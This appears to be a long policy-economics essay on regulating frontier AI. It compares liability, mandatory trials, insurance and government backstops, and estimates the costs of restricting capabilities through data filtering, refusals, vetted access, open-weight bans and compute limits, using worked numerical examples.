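Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. The developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. After a trial, the developer either releases the system or withdraws it. Without regulation, the developer takes into account the harm to itself but not to anyone else.

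A tax equal to the damage that actually occurs, or full liability, solves this problem if everyone agrees about the risk, but fails if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a release would earn $600 million but might do $2 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 40%, so the expected damage is $800 million and the release is not worthwhile. The developer puts the chance at 10%, expects to pay $200 million, and goes ahead. A developer with only $1 billion in assets would go ahead even if it agreed with the regulator, because it would expect to pay only $400 million.

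The regulator could instead charge for expected damage before release. In the model, such a tax can lead developers to the right final release decision, but not to the right trial size. Optimistic developers expect a trial to go well and tend to make it too large, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is. If the tax depended on what developers said they believed, they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

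In the model, the combination that works is a mandatory trial of limited size, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the system based on the results. In the example, a trial costs $50 million and reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous. The regulator estimates a 60% chance of a safe release worth $600 million, so the policy has an expected value of $310 million, compared with zero for a ban and a loss of $200 million for immediate release. The policy works even when developers cannot pay for the damage, because it does not rely on the threat of payment.

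Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate is more accurate, a regulator that can withhold approval will block useful systems. This is Shavell's argument for liability over regulation. A small trial also misses harms that appear only in wide use.

### Liability and the search for dangers

Regulators and courts both depend on developers to find out what their models can do. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from testing for dangers, because finding one creates evidence that a victim could use in court. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability but concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. Government bodies or neutral experts also need the power to check that developers investigate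 their models' risks properly.

In a hypothetical case, a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. A $2 million test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $40 million. Victims win compensation 30% of the time if the developer never tested, but 90% of the time if its records show that it knew about the flaw.

| Legal regime | What the developer does | Expected cost to society |
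|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor a testing rule | Nothing | $20 million |
| Liability only | Nothing | $20 million |
| Testing rule only | Tests but does not repair | $22 million |
| Both | Tests and repairs | $10 million |

With liability alone, the developer expects to pay $6 million if it does not test and $10 million if it tests and repairs what it finds, so it prefers not to test. With a testing rule alone, it learns about the flaw but has no reason to repair it. The two measures together halve the cost, although neither reduces it alone. Rules that produce information can thus be complements to liability in the economic sense, because liability gives the developer a reason to act on that information, whereas rules that directly require care tend to be substitutes for liability.

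A legislature could also reduce developers' incentive to avoid learning about risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest treating a developer's efforts to investigate risks as evidence of care, or using strict liability for certain risks. In the example, a strictly liable developer that was certain to be sued would expect to pay $20 million if it didn't test, so it would test voluntarily. If victims sued successfully only 40% of the time, it would expect to pay $8 million and would again choose not to test.

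*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) makes the strongest claim for liability. Weil argues that legislators cannot write a sensible safety rule or decide which models to approve until they roughly agree on how dangerous AI is, which they are far from doing. Liability doesn't require agreement, because developers pay according to the harm that actually occurs. Weil prefers strict liability because courts in negligence cases ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was drunk rather than whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. They would probably ask whether an AI company followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make a developer liable if its AI system did something that would be a wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended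 or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability partly because it makes developers pay for harms to outsiders even though they receive only part of the benefits.

Weil is right that legislators need not agree on the size of the risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues' result shows that the developer's own estimate still matters, because liability deters only developers who expect to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of being optimistic enough to release a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 67%. This matters little when harms are frequent and moderate, since early liability payments will correct the optimists' estimates, but that correction comes too late for a harm that happens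 only once.

### Leaving victims a reason to defend themselves

To produce the right mixture of restriction and defence, liability must also affect potential victims. In the baseline example, where the loss without any measures is 1,000 and both prices are 1, the best plan uses 9 units of each measure, for a total cost of 28. If the law makes developers compensate victims in full, victims gain nothing from defence and buy none. Developers then buy 30.6 units of restriction, and the total cost rises to 62.2.

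*Contributory negligence* solves this by denying compensation to victims who took too little care. If courts expect 9 units of defence, victims buy them to keep their right to compensation. Developers anticipate this and buy 9 units of restriction, which brings the total cost back to 28. A negligence standard for developers leads to the same result by another route. Developers buy the 9 units that the court requires and owe nothing, so victims bear the remaining losses and have a reason to buy 9 units of defence. (Many courts now reduce a careless victim's compensation instead of denying it.)

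These rules differ more when defence becomes cheaper. The table shows the results when the price of defence falls to 1/8. The best plan then has 4 units of restriction and 39 of defence.

| Liability rule | Restriction, x | Defence, y | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 88.4 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| Developers always compensate in full | 30.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 62.2 |
| Developers compensate victims with at least 9 units of defence | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20.1 |
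| Developers compensate victims with at least 39 units of defence | 4 | 39 | 5 | 13.9 |
| Developers pay only if they have under 9 units of restriction | 9 | 27.3 | 3.5 | 15.9 |

Under unconditional compensation, victims still buy no defence after its price falls, so developers cannot relax their restrictions. Society would be better off with no liability. Contributory negligence achieves the full benefit of the lower price only if courts raise the standard for victims from 9 to 39. If courts are slow to update their standards, a negligence rule for developers does better, because victims who bear the remaining losses buy more defence without a court requiring it.

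The right standard of care for victims depends on what they can reasonably do to protect themselves. A court might expect a large hospital to install a critical security patch within weeks, but allow a small water utility more time. It could expect nothing from bystanders infected with an engineered pathogen. Where victims cannot reduce a loss by defending themselves, contributory negligence should not reduce the developer's liability.

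Money never fully compensates for death or serious injury, so victims have a reason to protect themselves even when the developer is liable. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) shows that this can lead to precautions being taken by the side for which they cost more. Suppose a developer could remove a danger for 4, or victims could protect themselves for 6. The harm would be 20, and the developer would have to pay 10 of it. If victims expect the developer to act, they do nothing, and the developer spends 4 to avoid paying 10. If they expect it not to act, they spend 6 to avoid an uncompensated loss of 10, and the developer then has no reason to act. Both outcomes are stable, but the second costs more. A safety rule requiring the developer to remove the danger would leave only the first.

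## Insurance for AI harms

Liability divides a loss between developers and victims, but either side can pass its share to an insurer. A company with insurance has less to lose from an attack, so it may take less care. An insurer can encourage more care by charging careful customers less. Ehrlich and Becker (1972) worked out when insurance replaces other precautions and when it encourages them in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*.

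### Insurance, backups and patches

Market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes because both move money from good outcomes to bad ones. A hospital that buys either backups or an insurance policy has slightly less money in a normal year and more after an attack. Suppose an attack would cost it $4 million, and y units of backups at $10,000 each divide that loss by 1 + y. If insurance costs π for each dollar of cover, the hospital should add backups until the last one saves as much in premiums as it costs:

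π × 4,000,000 / (1 + y)² = 10,000

When insurance costs 1 cent per dollar of cover, the hospital buys one unit of backups and insures the remaining $2 million. At 2.25 cents, it buys two units, as long as it still wants some cover. Cheaper insurance therefore leads to fewer backups, which isn't necessarily a problem, because if the chance of an attack is 1%, the second unit would cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

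With self-protection, the result depends on whether the premium reflects the precautions. Suppose a company has 100 and faces a 10% chance of an attack that costs 95. Patching its software costs 3 and halves that chance, which reduces the expected loss by 4.75. The table shows the certain income that two owners would consider as good as each gamble. The cautious owner's utility is the logarithm of income, and the very cautious owner's is −1/income. The insured companies are fully covered and pay a premium equal to their expected loss.

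| | Without patching | With patching | Does the owner patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious owner, uninsured | 74.1 | 79.9 | Yes |
| Very cautious owner, uninsured | 34.5 | 28.7 | No |
| Either owner, premium fixed at 9.5 | 90.5 | 87.5 | No |
| Either owner, premium falls to 4.75 with patching | 90.5 | 92.3 | Yes |

The fixed premium removes the cautious owner's reason to patch, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. The insurer would lose money at a fixed premium of 4.75, because owners would not patch and their claims would average 9.5. When the premium falls with the risk, both owners patch. The very cautious owner patches only with this kind of insurance, so for that owner insurance and self-protection are complements.

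Premiums also affect how much restriction society needs. If insurers cover all victims in full at a fixed premium, victims buy no defence, so society needs more restriction, as it does when developers compensate victims unconditionally.

### Risk aversion and losses that money cannot replace

Without insurance, the very cautious owner refuses to patch because the attack might still succeed, leaving the company with 2 instead of 5. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion raises self-insurance but can raise or lower self-protection. The next table adds an owner who cares only about average income, and backups that cost 4 and reduce the loss from 95 to 65.

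| Uninsured owner | No precaution | Patching | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the average | 90.5 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Cautious | 74.1 | 79.9 | 85.7 |
| Very cautious | 34.5 | 28.7 | 79.4 |

The backups save only 3 on average, so the first owner does not want them. The other two do, because the money arrives when they need it most.

Restriction mostly lowers the probability of harm, so greater risk aversion does not in itself justify more of it. A very cautious owner may be reluctant to pay for restriction because, if the harm happens anyway, they will have less money left when they need it. This reason doesn't apply if AI causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to use the money.

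Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that the market values properly but, as Cook and Graham point out, not irreplaceable ones. People buy insurance to have money in the situations where it is most useful. A parent would pay a great deal to prevent a child's death but may buy no insurance on the child's life, because the death would not increase the parent's need for money. Premiums can therefore understate the value of prevention. At the value of life that Jones uses, $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, but it lowers the fair premium on a $500,000 life insurance policy by only $5,000.

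### Whether insured people take less care

People with more insurance against natural disasters tend to take more precautions. Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2019) therefore argue that insurance and prevention may be complements. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes the pattern to insurance buyers tending to be worried or risk-averse.

Under that explanation, insurance and flood-proofing go together, but they may not be complements in the economic sense. Suppose that, without insurance, 60% of worried households and 20% of unworried ones would flood-proof their homes, and that insurance lowers each rate by 10 percentage points. If all the worried households and none of the others buy insurance, 50% of insured homes and 20% of uninsured homes will be flood-proofed. Flood-proofing is then more common among insured homes, even though insurance reduces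 it.

Studies of drivers come closer to separating the two effects. Trout cites Jin and Vasserman's study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but the drivers who signed up also became 30% safer afterwards. This fits Ehrlich and Becker's result for premiums that depend on how much care the insured person takes. Cohen and Dehejia, by contrast, found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance in general.

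The effect of insurance on harm also seems to depend on how large and how frequent the losses are. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increases harm and at best reduces it slightly, while insurance against rare disasters such as oil spills appears to reduce it. In an experiment, Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020) found less moral hazard when losses were very unlikely, perhaps because people ignore such risks whether or not they are insured. Trout warns that few studies can isolate the effect of insurance on precautions.

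Insurance can also change what attackers do. Kidnappers may prefer insured victims because they expect a larger ransom, and ransomware gangs have the same incentive. Kidnap insurers in the main markets have worked to limit this effect, and Trout attributes much of their success to there being few of them. Cyber insurers have found it harder to coordinate.

### When insurers would make frontier developers safer

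Insurance can improve a developer's safety only if the developer would otherwise take too little care. Trout gives several reasons to expect this at the AI frontier: companies are racing for market share, safety research also helps competitors, one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Developers' inability to pay is a smaller part of the argument. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, though most smaller developers could not in 2025.

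Fair premiums do little about the race. A developer that pays its expected damages in advance faces roughly the same costs and benefits as before. Insurers have to do more than set prices, for example by inspecting developers, funding safety research or refusing cover to those without certain safeguards. Trout finds that they make more effort under these conditions:

- They cover a few large customers, because detailed inspections of many small ones cost too much.
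- They cover catastrophes, for which they cannot wait until claims teach them the risk.
- They specialise in one industry, ideally as a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own.
- They face few competitors who could profit from their safety work without paying for it.

American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium to the results.

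Liability law matters too, because an insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid blame. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, since courts often judge whether a company took enough care by what is common practice in its industry. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability, which leaves insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

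The market is unlikely to produce these conditions by itself. Trout proposes requiring the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because its risk estimates would be as optimistic as the parent's. A mandate for many companies to carry about $100 million each, with the usual exclusions, would change little.

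Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, but the insurers said they might not offer cover much above $500 million. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if developers did not, would require insurers to form a joint pool.

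Insurers have few claims to learn from when disasters are rare, but experience in the nuclear industry suggests that they can still price the risk. Premiums around 1980 implied one serious accident in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study had estimated one in 20,000. Later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. But insurers did not foresee the attacks of September 2001, and had covered terrorism without charge until then. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger, provided they have recognised it.

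Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones, and that AI will be harder. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on sector and scale, would discourage excessive deployment. That is a weaker benefit than safer models. A developer would save money by limiting how widely it deployed a model, but not by testing it better. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.)

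### The market in 2026

Most insurance against AI harms is accidental, provided by policies that cover losses from AI without mentioning it, such as cyber and general liability insurance. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this *silent coverage* made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. As with the fixed premium in the patching example, a company that closely limits what its AI agents can do pays the same for silent coverage as one that does not.

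Insurers have started to remove this cover. Since January 2026, a standard form has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have written their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Existing policies also tend to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

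A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks, including false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. These policies cover up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues expect the largest companies to need ten to a hundred times as much.

Insurers lack the data to price much larger policies. AI companies keep detailed records of their own failures but rarely share them, public databases miss many incidents, and lawsuits often end in private settlements. An AI agent can also fail without anyone noticing, because it keeps producing plausible but wrong results. Even good records would quickly become outdated, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

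Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business applications. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If the losses all depend on one flaw in a shared model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion once in a century.

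Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This protects insurers but leaves customers exposed to a risk they can hardly control. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because without good logs nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss.

One proposal would make up for missing claims data by testing each system regularly and basing its premium partly on the results. Insurers would also pool their incident records, as malpractice insurers did for anaesthesia. Anaesthetists who adopted the practices developed from those pooled claims got premium discounts of 15–25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances may have contributed.

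Cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. If insurers set similar conditions for AI risks, policies for ordinary businesses would mainly encourage defence, while liability policies for developers would mainly encourage restriction and safer design.

### Government as insurer of last resort

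Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, the government is already the insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. Developers pay nothing for this implicit protection, which gives them less reason to take care.

An explicit *backstop*, a public promise to pay losses above a set amount, can keep private insurers in the market. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Construction projects stopped and airlines grounded planes until governments intervened. The United States then created a federal programme that shares large terrorism losses with insurers, and private cover returned.

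Nuclear power is the usual model for AI insurance. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, clarified who was liable and added government cover for larger losses. Today private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, and all reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but Trout's earlier article notes that the United States phased out its promise to indemnify operators as the industry took on more of the risk, so this layer is now closer to an expectation of government help than to an insurance policy.

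The shared second layer gives every nuclear operator a financial interest in the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then fell sharply. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for frontier AI developers, with a government backstop for losses beyond its coverage.

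The main objection to a public backstop is that it can subsidise risk. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, private layers cover the first $13.5 billion, and private premiums equal expected payments. Two precautions each cost $200 million a year. One halves the chance of the disaster and the other halves its size. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars per year.

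| Precaution | Expected harm avoided | Premium saved if public cover is free | Premium saved if government charges by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance | 500 | 67.5 | 500 |
| Halves the size | 500 | 0 | 500 |

With free public cover, the developer buys neither precaution, although both are worth their cost. It has no reason to make the disaster smaller, because even a $50 billion loss would exhaust the private layers. A fixed public premium would have the same effect.

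Even without a government backstop, a developer with few assets would ignore most of a $100 billion loss. It also pays nothing for an implicit bailout, whereas an explicit programme at least lets the government demand premiums and security measures in return for cover.

Experience with such premiums is discouraging. The American terrorism insurance programme charges an essentially flat rate, and only after an attack. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky found signs that the programme makes insurers less careful than similar programmes in other countries do. Price-Anderson does not adjust its charges to risk either, and the federal flood insurance programme has struggled to set accurate prices. For AI, the government might know more than private insurers if it secretly tests models for dangerous capabilities. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from these tests with insurers.

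No insurance could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout argues that the government could still charge developers for the risk and spend the money on safety. The charge would work as a tax, and its size would depend on the government's estimate of the danger.

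## Estimating the cost of restricting AI capabilities

A tax on developers, a liability rule or a safety standard can lead to the right amount of restriction only if someone knows roughly what restriction costs. Most of the earlier examples assumed a constant price, r, for restriction. In practice, developers and governments can choose among measures that range from cheap to very expensive, so the price of further restriction depends on how much is already in place. A marginal cost curve ranks these measures from cheapest to most expensive.

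### Building the curve

The analyst can measure what a restriction achieves in months of delay before a given group obtains a given capability, for example before amateur criminals get a model that can build working attacks on common software. This is better than counting refused requests, because a refusal achieves nothing if the user gets the same answer elsewhere. The group has to be specific, since a restriction that delays amateurs for a year may delay a state agency for a week.

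The cost of each measure has four parts. Developers pay for compliance, such as staff who vet customers. Users get a model that may perform worse on permitted work, and they lose the benefits of work that the measure prevents altogether. Governments pay for enforcement. Transfers between parties don't count, so if a customer leaves one developer for another, society loses only the difference in what the customer gets.

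The analyst then divides each measure's extra cost by the months of delay it adds beyond the measures already in place. Attackers will use whichever route opens first, so the delay is the shortest wait on any route. The table illustrates this with two routes, a hosted model and an open-weight equivalent. Each row adds a measure to those above it, and the costs are invented figures in millions of dollars.

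| Measure added | Wait for hosted model (months) | Wait for open weights (months) | Delay (months) | Extra cost | Cost per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 | – | – |
| Filter training data | 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusals and account checks | 4 | 7 | 4 | 45 | 15 |
| Vetted customers only | 12 | 7 | 7 | 150 | 50 |
| Ban on open weights | 12 | 18 | 12 | 600 | 120 |

If each month of delay prevents $80 million of harm, society should adopt every measure except the ban. If better defence lowers the value of a month to $60 million, the best choice stays the same. If it lowers the value to $40 million, society should stop vetting customers and accept a delay of four months. Here, restriction changes in jumps as defence gets cheaper, whereas it changed gradually in the cube-root example.

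The order of the measures affects their cost. The ban adds five months when introduced last but would add nothing if introduced first, because attackers could use the hosted model immediately. Restrictions on different routes can therefore complement one another, even if restriction as a whole is a substitute for defence.

### Filtering training data

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The best evidence on hacking comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the model's growing ability to attack software to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then tested whether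 the model could build attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The released version solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

The filter doubled the failure rate but delayed progress in hacking only slightly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The filter undid a sixth of the improvement between the two models when measured in percentage points, or about a quarter when measured by the odds of solving a task. If the improvement took around three months, the filter set hacking ability back by two to four weeks.

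Attackers may have lost even less. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. For someone who can download either model, the filter lowered the best available score by 4.8 percentage points instead of 9.5.

It is harder to determine how much the filter reduced the model's performance on ordinary work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A filtered model can evidently still be excellent at ordinary coding, but measuring the loss would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison of hacking ability with and without a filter. This would be even more useful if it also covered ordinary work.

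Filtering training data may work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also did not regain the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Hacking is probably harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

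### Refusals and vetted access

Refusals cost little to run, but they also block legitimate work. Campbell and colleagues measured a 12.2% refusal rate for defenders, whose requests look unusually suspicious. Most users presumably get far fewer refusals, but even a low rate can be expensive because legitimate requests vastly outnumber malicious ones.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that each mistaken refusal costs a user $2 of time. A filter that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others blocks about 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one, at a cost of $222. A stricter setting catches 95% but wrongly refuses 2%. For each additional malicious request it stops, it refuses 2,000 more legitimate ones, at a cost of $4,000. The marginal cost of a single measure can therefore rise steeply as the measure is made stricter, which an average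 refusal rate does not show.

Refusals might also delay developers who copy a model by training on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. A copier can't learn from answers that the original model refuses to give, which could help explain why K3 was much weaker than the best American models at building attacks. If so, refusals on hosted models also delay the arrival of open-weight models with these capabilities, and the table above understates the value of refusals.

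Vetting users may be cheap, but everyone who fails the checks or never applies loses access to the model. One way to price their wait is by how fast AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a user who is always one month behind pays about 24% more for the same results, and a user who is four months behind pays about 2.35 times as much. Someone who would have spent $1,000 a month on AI would need an extra $240 or $1,350 a month, respectively.

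These sums are upper limits for work that the older model can also do, because the user could save money by doing less of it. They leave out work that only the newer model can do, which may be most of the loss for a frontier model. The rate at which prices fall is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for a given performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make a month's delay cost 14–21% instead of 24%. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so prices for office work may fall at a different rate.

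### Withdrawals, bans and limits on computing power

A government can also take a model off the market after release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

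Anthropic's lost sales over those 19 days would be a poor measure of the cost to society. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers would have spent $100 million on the models, and that rivals' models can do the same work for $120 million. Anthropic loses $100 million in revenue, but most of it goes to rivals, and its customers lose at most $20 million plus the cost of switching. Customers who cannot switch lose more, since the work may be worth far more to them than the price of the model. Some costs also outlast the withdrawal. For example, a customer who fears another withdrawal may pay to keep a second supplier ready.

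On the benefit side, a temporary withdrawal delays attackers by no more than its own length.

Banning open weights would raise prices for people who now rely on them. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model trails the closed leader by three points on a general index and costs 60% as much. A user who is content with the open model could have to pay up to two thirds more after a ban. (Mozilla develops open-source software and argues for open models.)

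Other losses would have no market price. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A ban on only the most capable models might not affect such uses, so the cost depends heavily on which models the government restricts.

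Limits on access to computing power would be costlier still if they had to stop small-scale misuse. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated disinformation, spear-phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases, using AI models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more than enough computing power for any campaign. Ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls, needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also disrupt much legitimate research and business. Puri acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough to carry out all the campaigns, but expects that they soon will be.

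### Why the curve rises over time

All of these costs are for a single point in time. As Toner argued, restricting a fixed capability gets more expensive every year because reproducing it gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard example. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 by 2024.

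Today's decline has two main sources. Chips improve, with performance per dollar rising by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field. Better algorithms and data also reduce the amount of computing that a given capability requires, but estimates of this effect differ widely:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate from Epoch AI that the necessary computing halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year.
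- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold, and possibly ten-fold or more.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models that reached each level with the least computing so far. It gets a 60-fold fall from an average with subjective weights and a 16-fold fall from the median.

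The next table combines each estimate with the improvement in chips. The last column shows how long it would take for the cost of training a capability to fall from $100 million to $1 million, assuming the trend continues and computing is the only cost.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in training cost | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years |
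| 10-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | 24-fold | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 89-fold | 1.0 year |

The estimates of the yearly rate differ by a factor of about 20, but the estimates of the time differ by only a factor of three. Within about one to three years, a restriction on training a fixed capability would have to cover organisations with a million dollars to spend.

Enforcement costs rise with the number of organisations able to develop the restricted capability. If supervising each developer costs $2 million a year and the number of capable developers grows from 5 to 50, the annual cost rises from $10 million to $100 million for the same protection. The protection may also get worse, because a single developer that escapes supervision and publishes its model weights can end the delay in access to the capability for everyone.

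Toner considers training at the frontier easier to control, and its cost is rising 3.5-fold a year rather than falling. Based on the first two rows of the table, reproducing last year's best model costs between a fifteenth and a fiftieth as much as training this year's.

People who download a model don't have to train it, so the relevant cost for them is running it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that this cost has also been falling, by about 47% a quarter since 2023. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score on a set of older benchmarks fell about ten-fold in a year. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. If large models followed the same trend, an equally capable model could run on six or seven a year later.

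### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how much time a developer can gain by keeping its own model closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind at release.

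Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on its index of general capability. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because closed models improve in jumps, so an open model may match a closed model's score from four months ago and still be far behind the newest release.

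| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, best open model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General capability, best American open model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
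| The Decoder, citing Britain's AI Security Institute | Capability of open models, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

Open models thus seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general, as one would expect if refusals and filters had some effect. But the evidence is thin. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests, and Barry's estimate predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

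There is no clear trend in the lag either. The British institute's estimate was six to ten months at the start of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. A June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. All of these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer that delays its release can gain more time than the table shows.

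### Unseen benefits, overlapping measures and other countries

The largest cost of restriction is often the hardest to observe. A developer can count refused requests and rejected applicants, but not the people who never asked or the discoveries they would have made. Prices help to estimate the value of work that people already do with AI, but are almost no help with work that has not begun. Developers could learn more by experiment. If a vetted programme has more qualified applicants than places, the developer could choose among them by lottery and later compare what the admitted and rejected applicants achieved. This would measure the loss to people who applied, but not to those who didn't.

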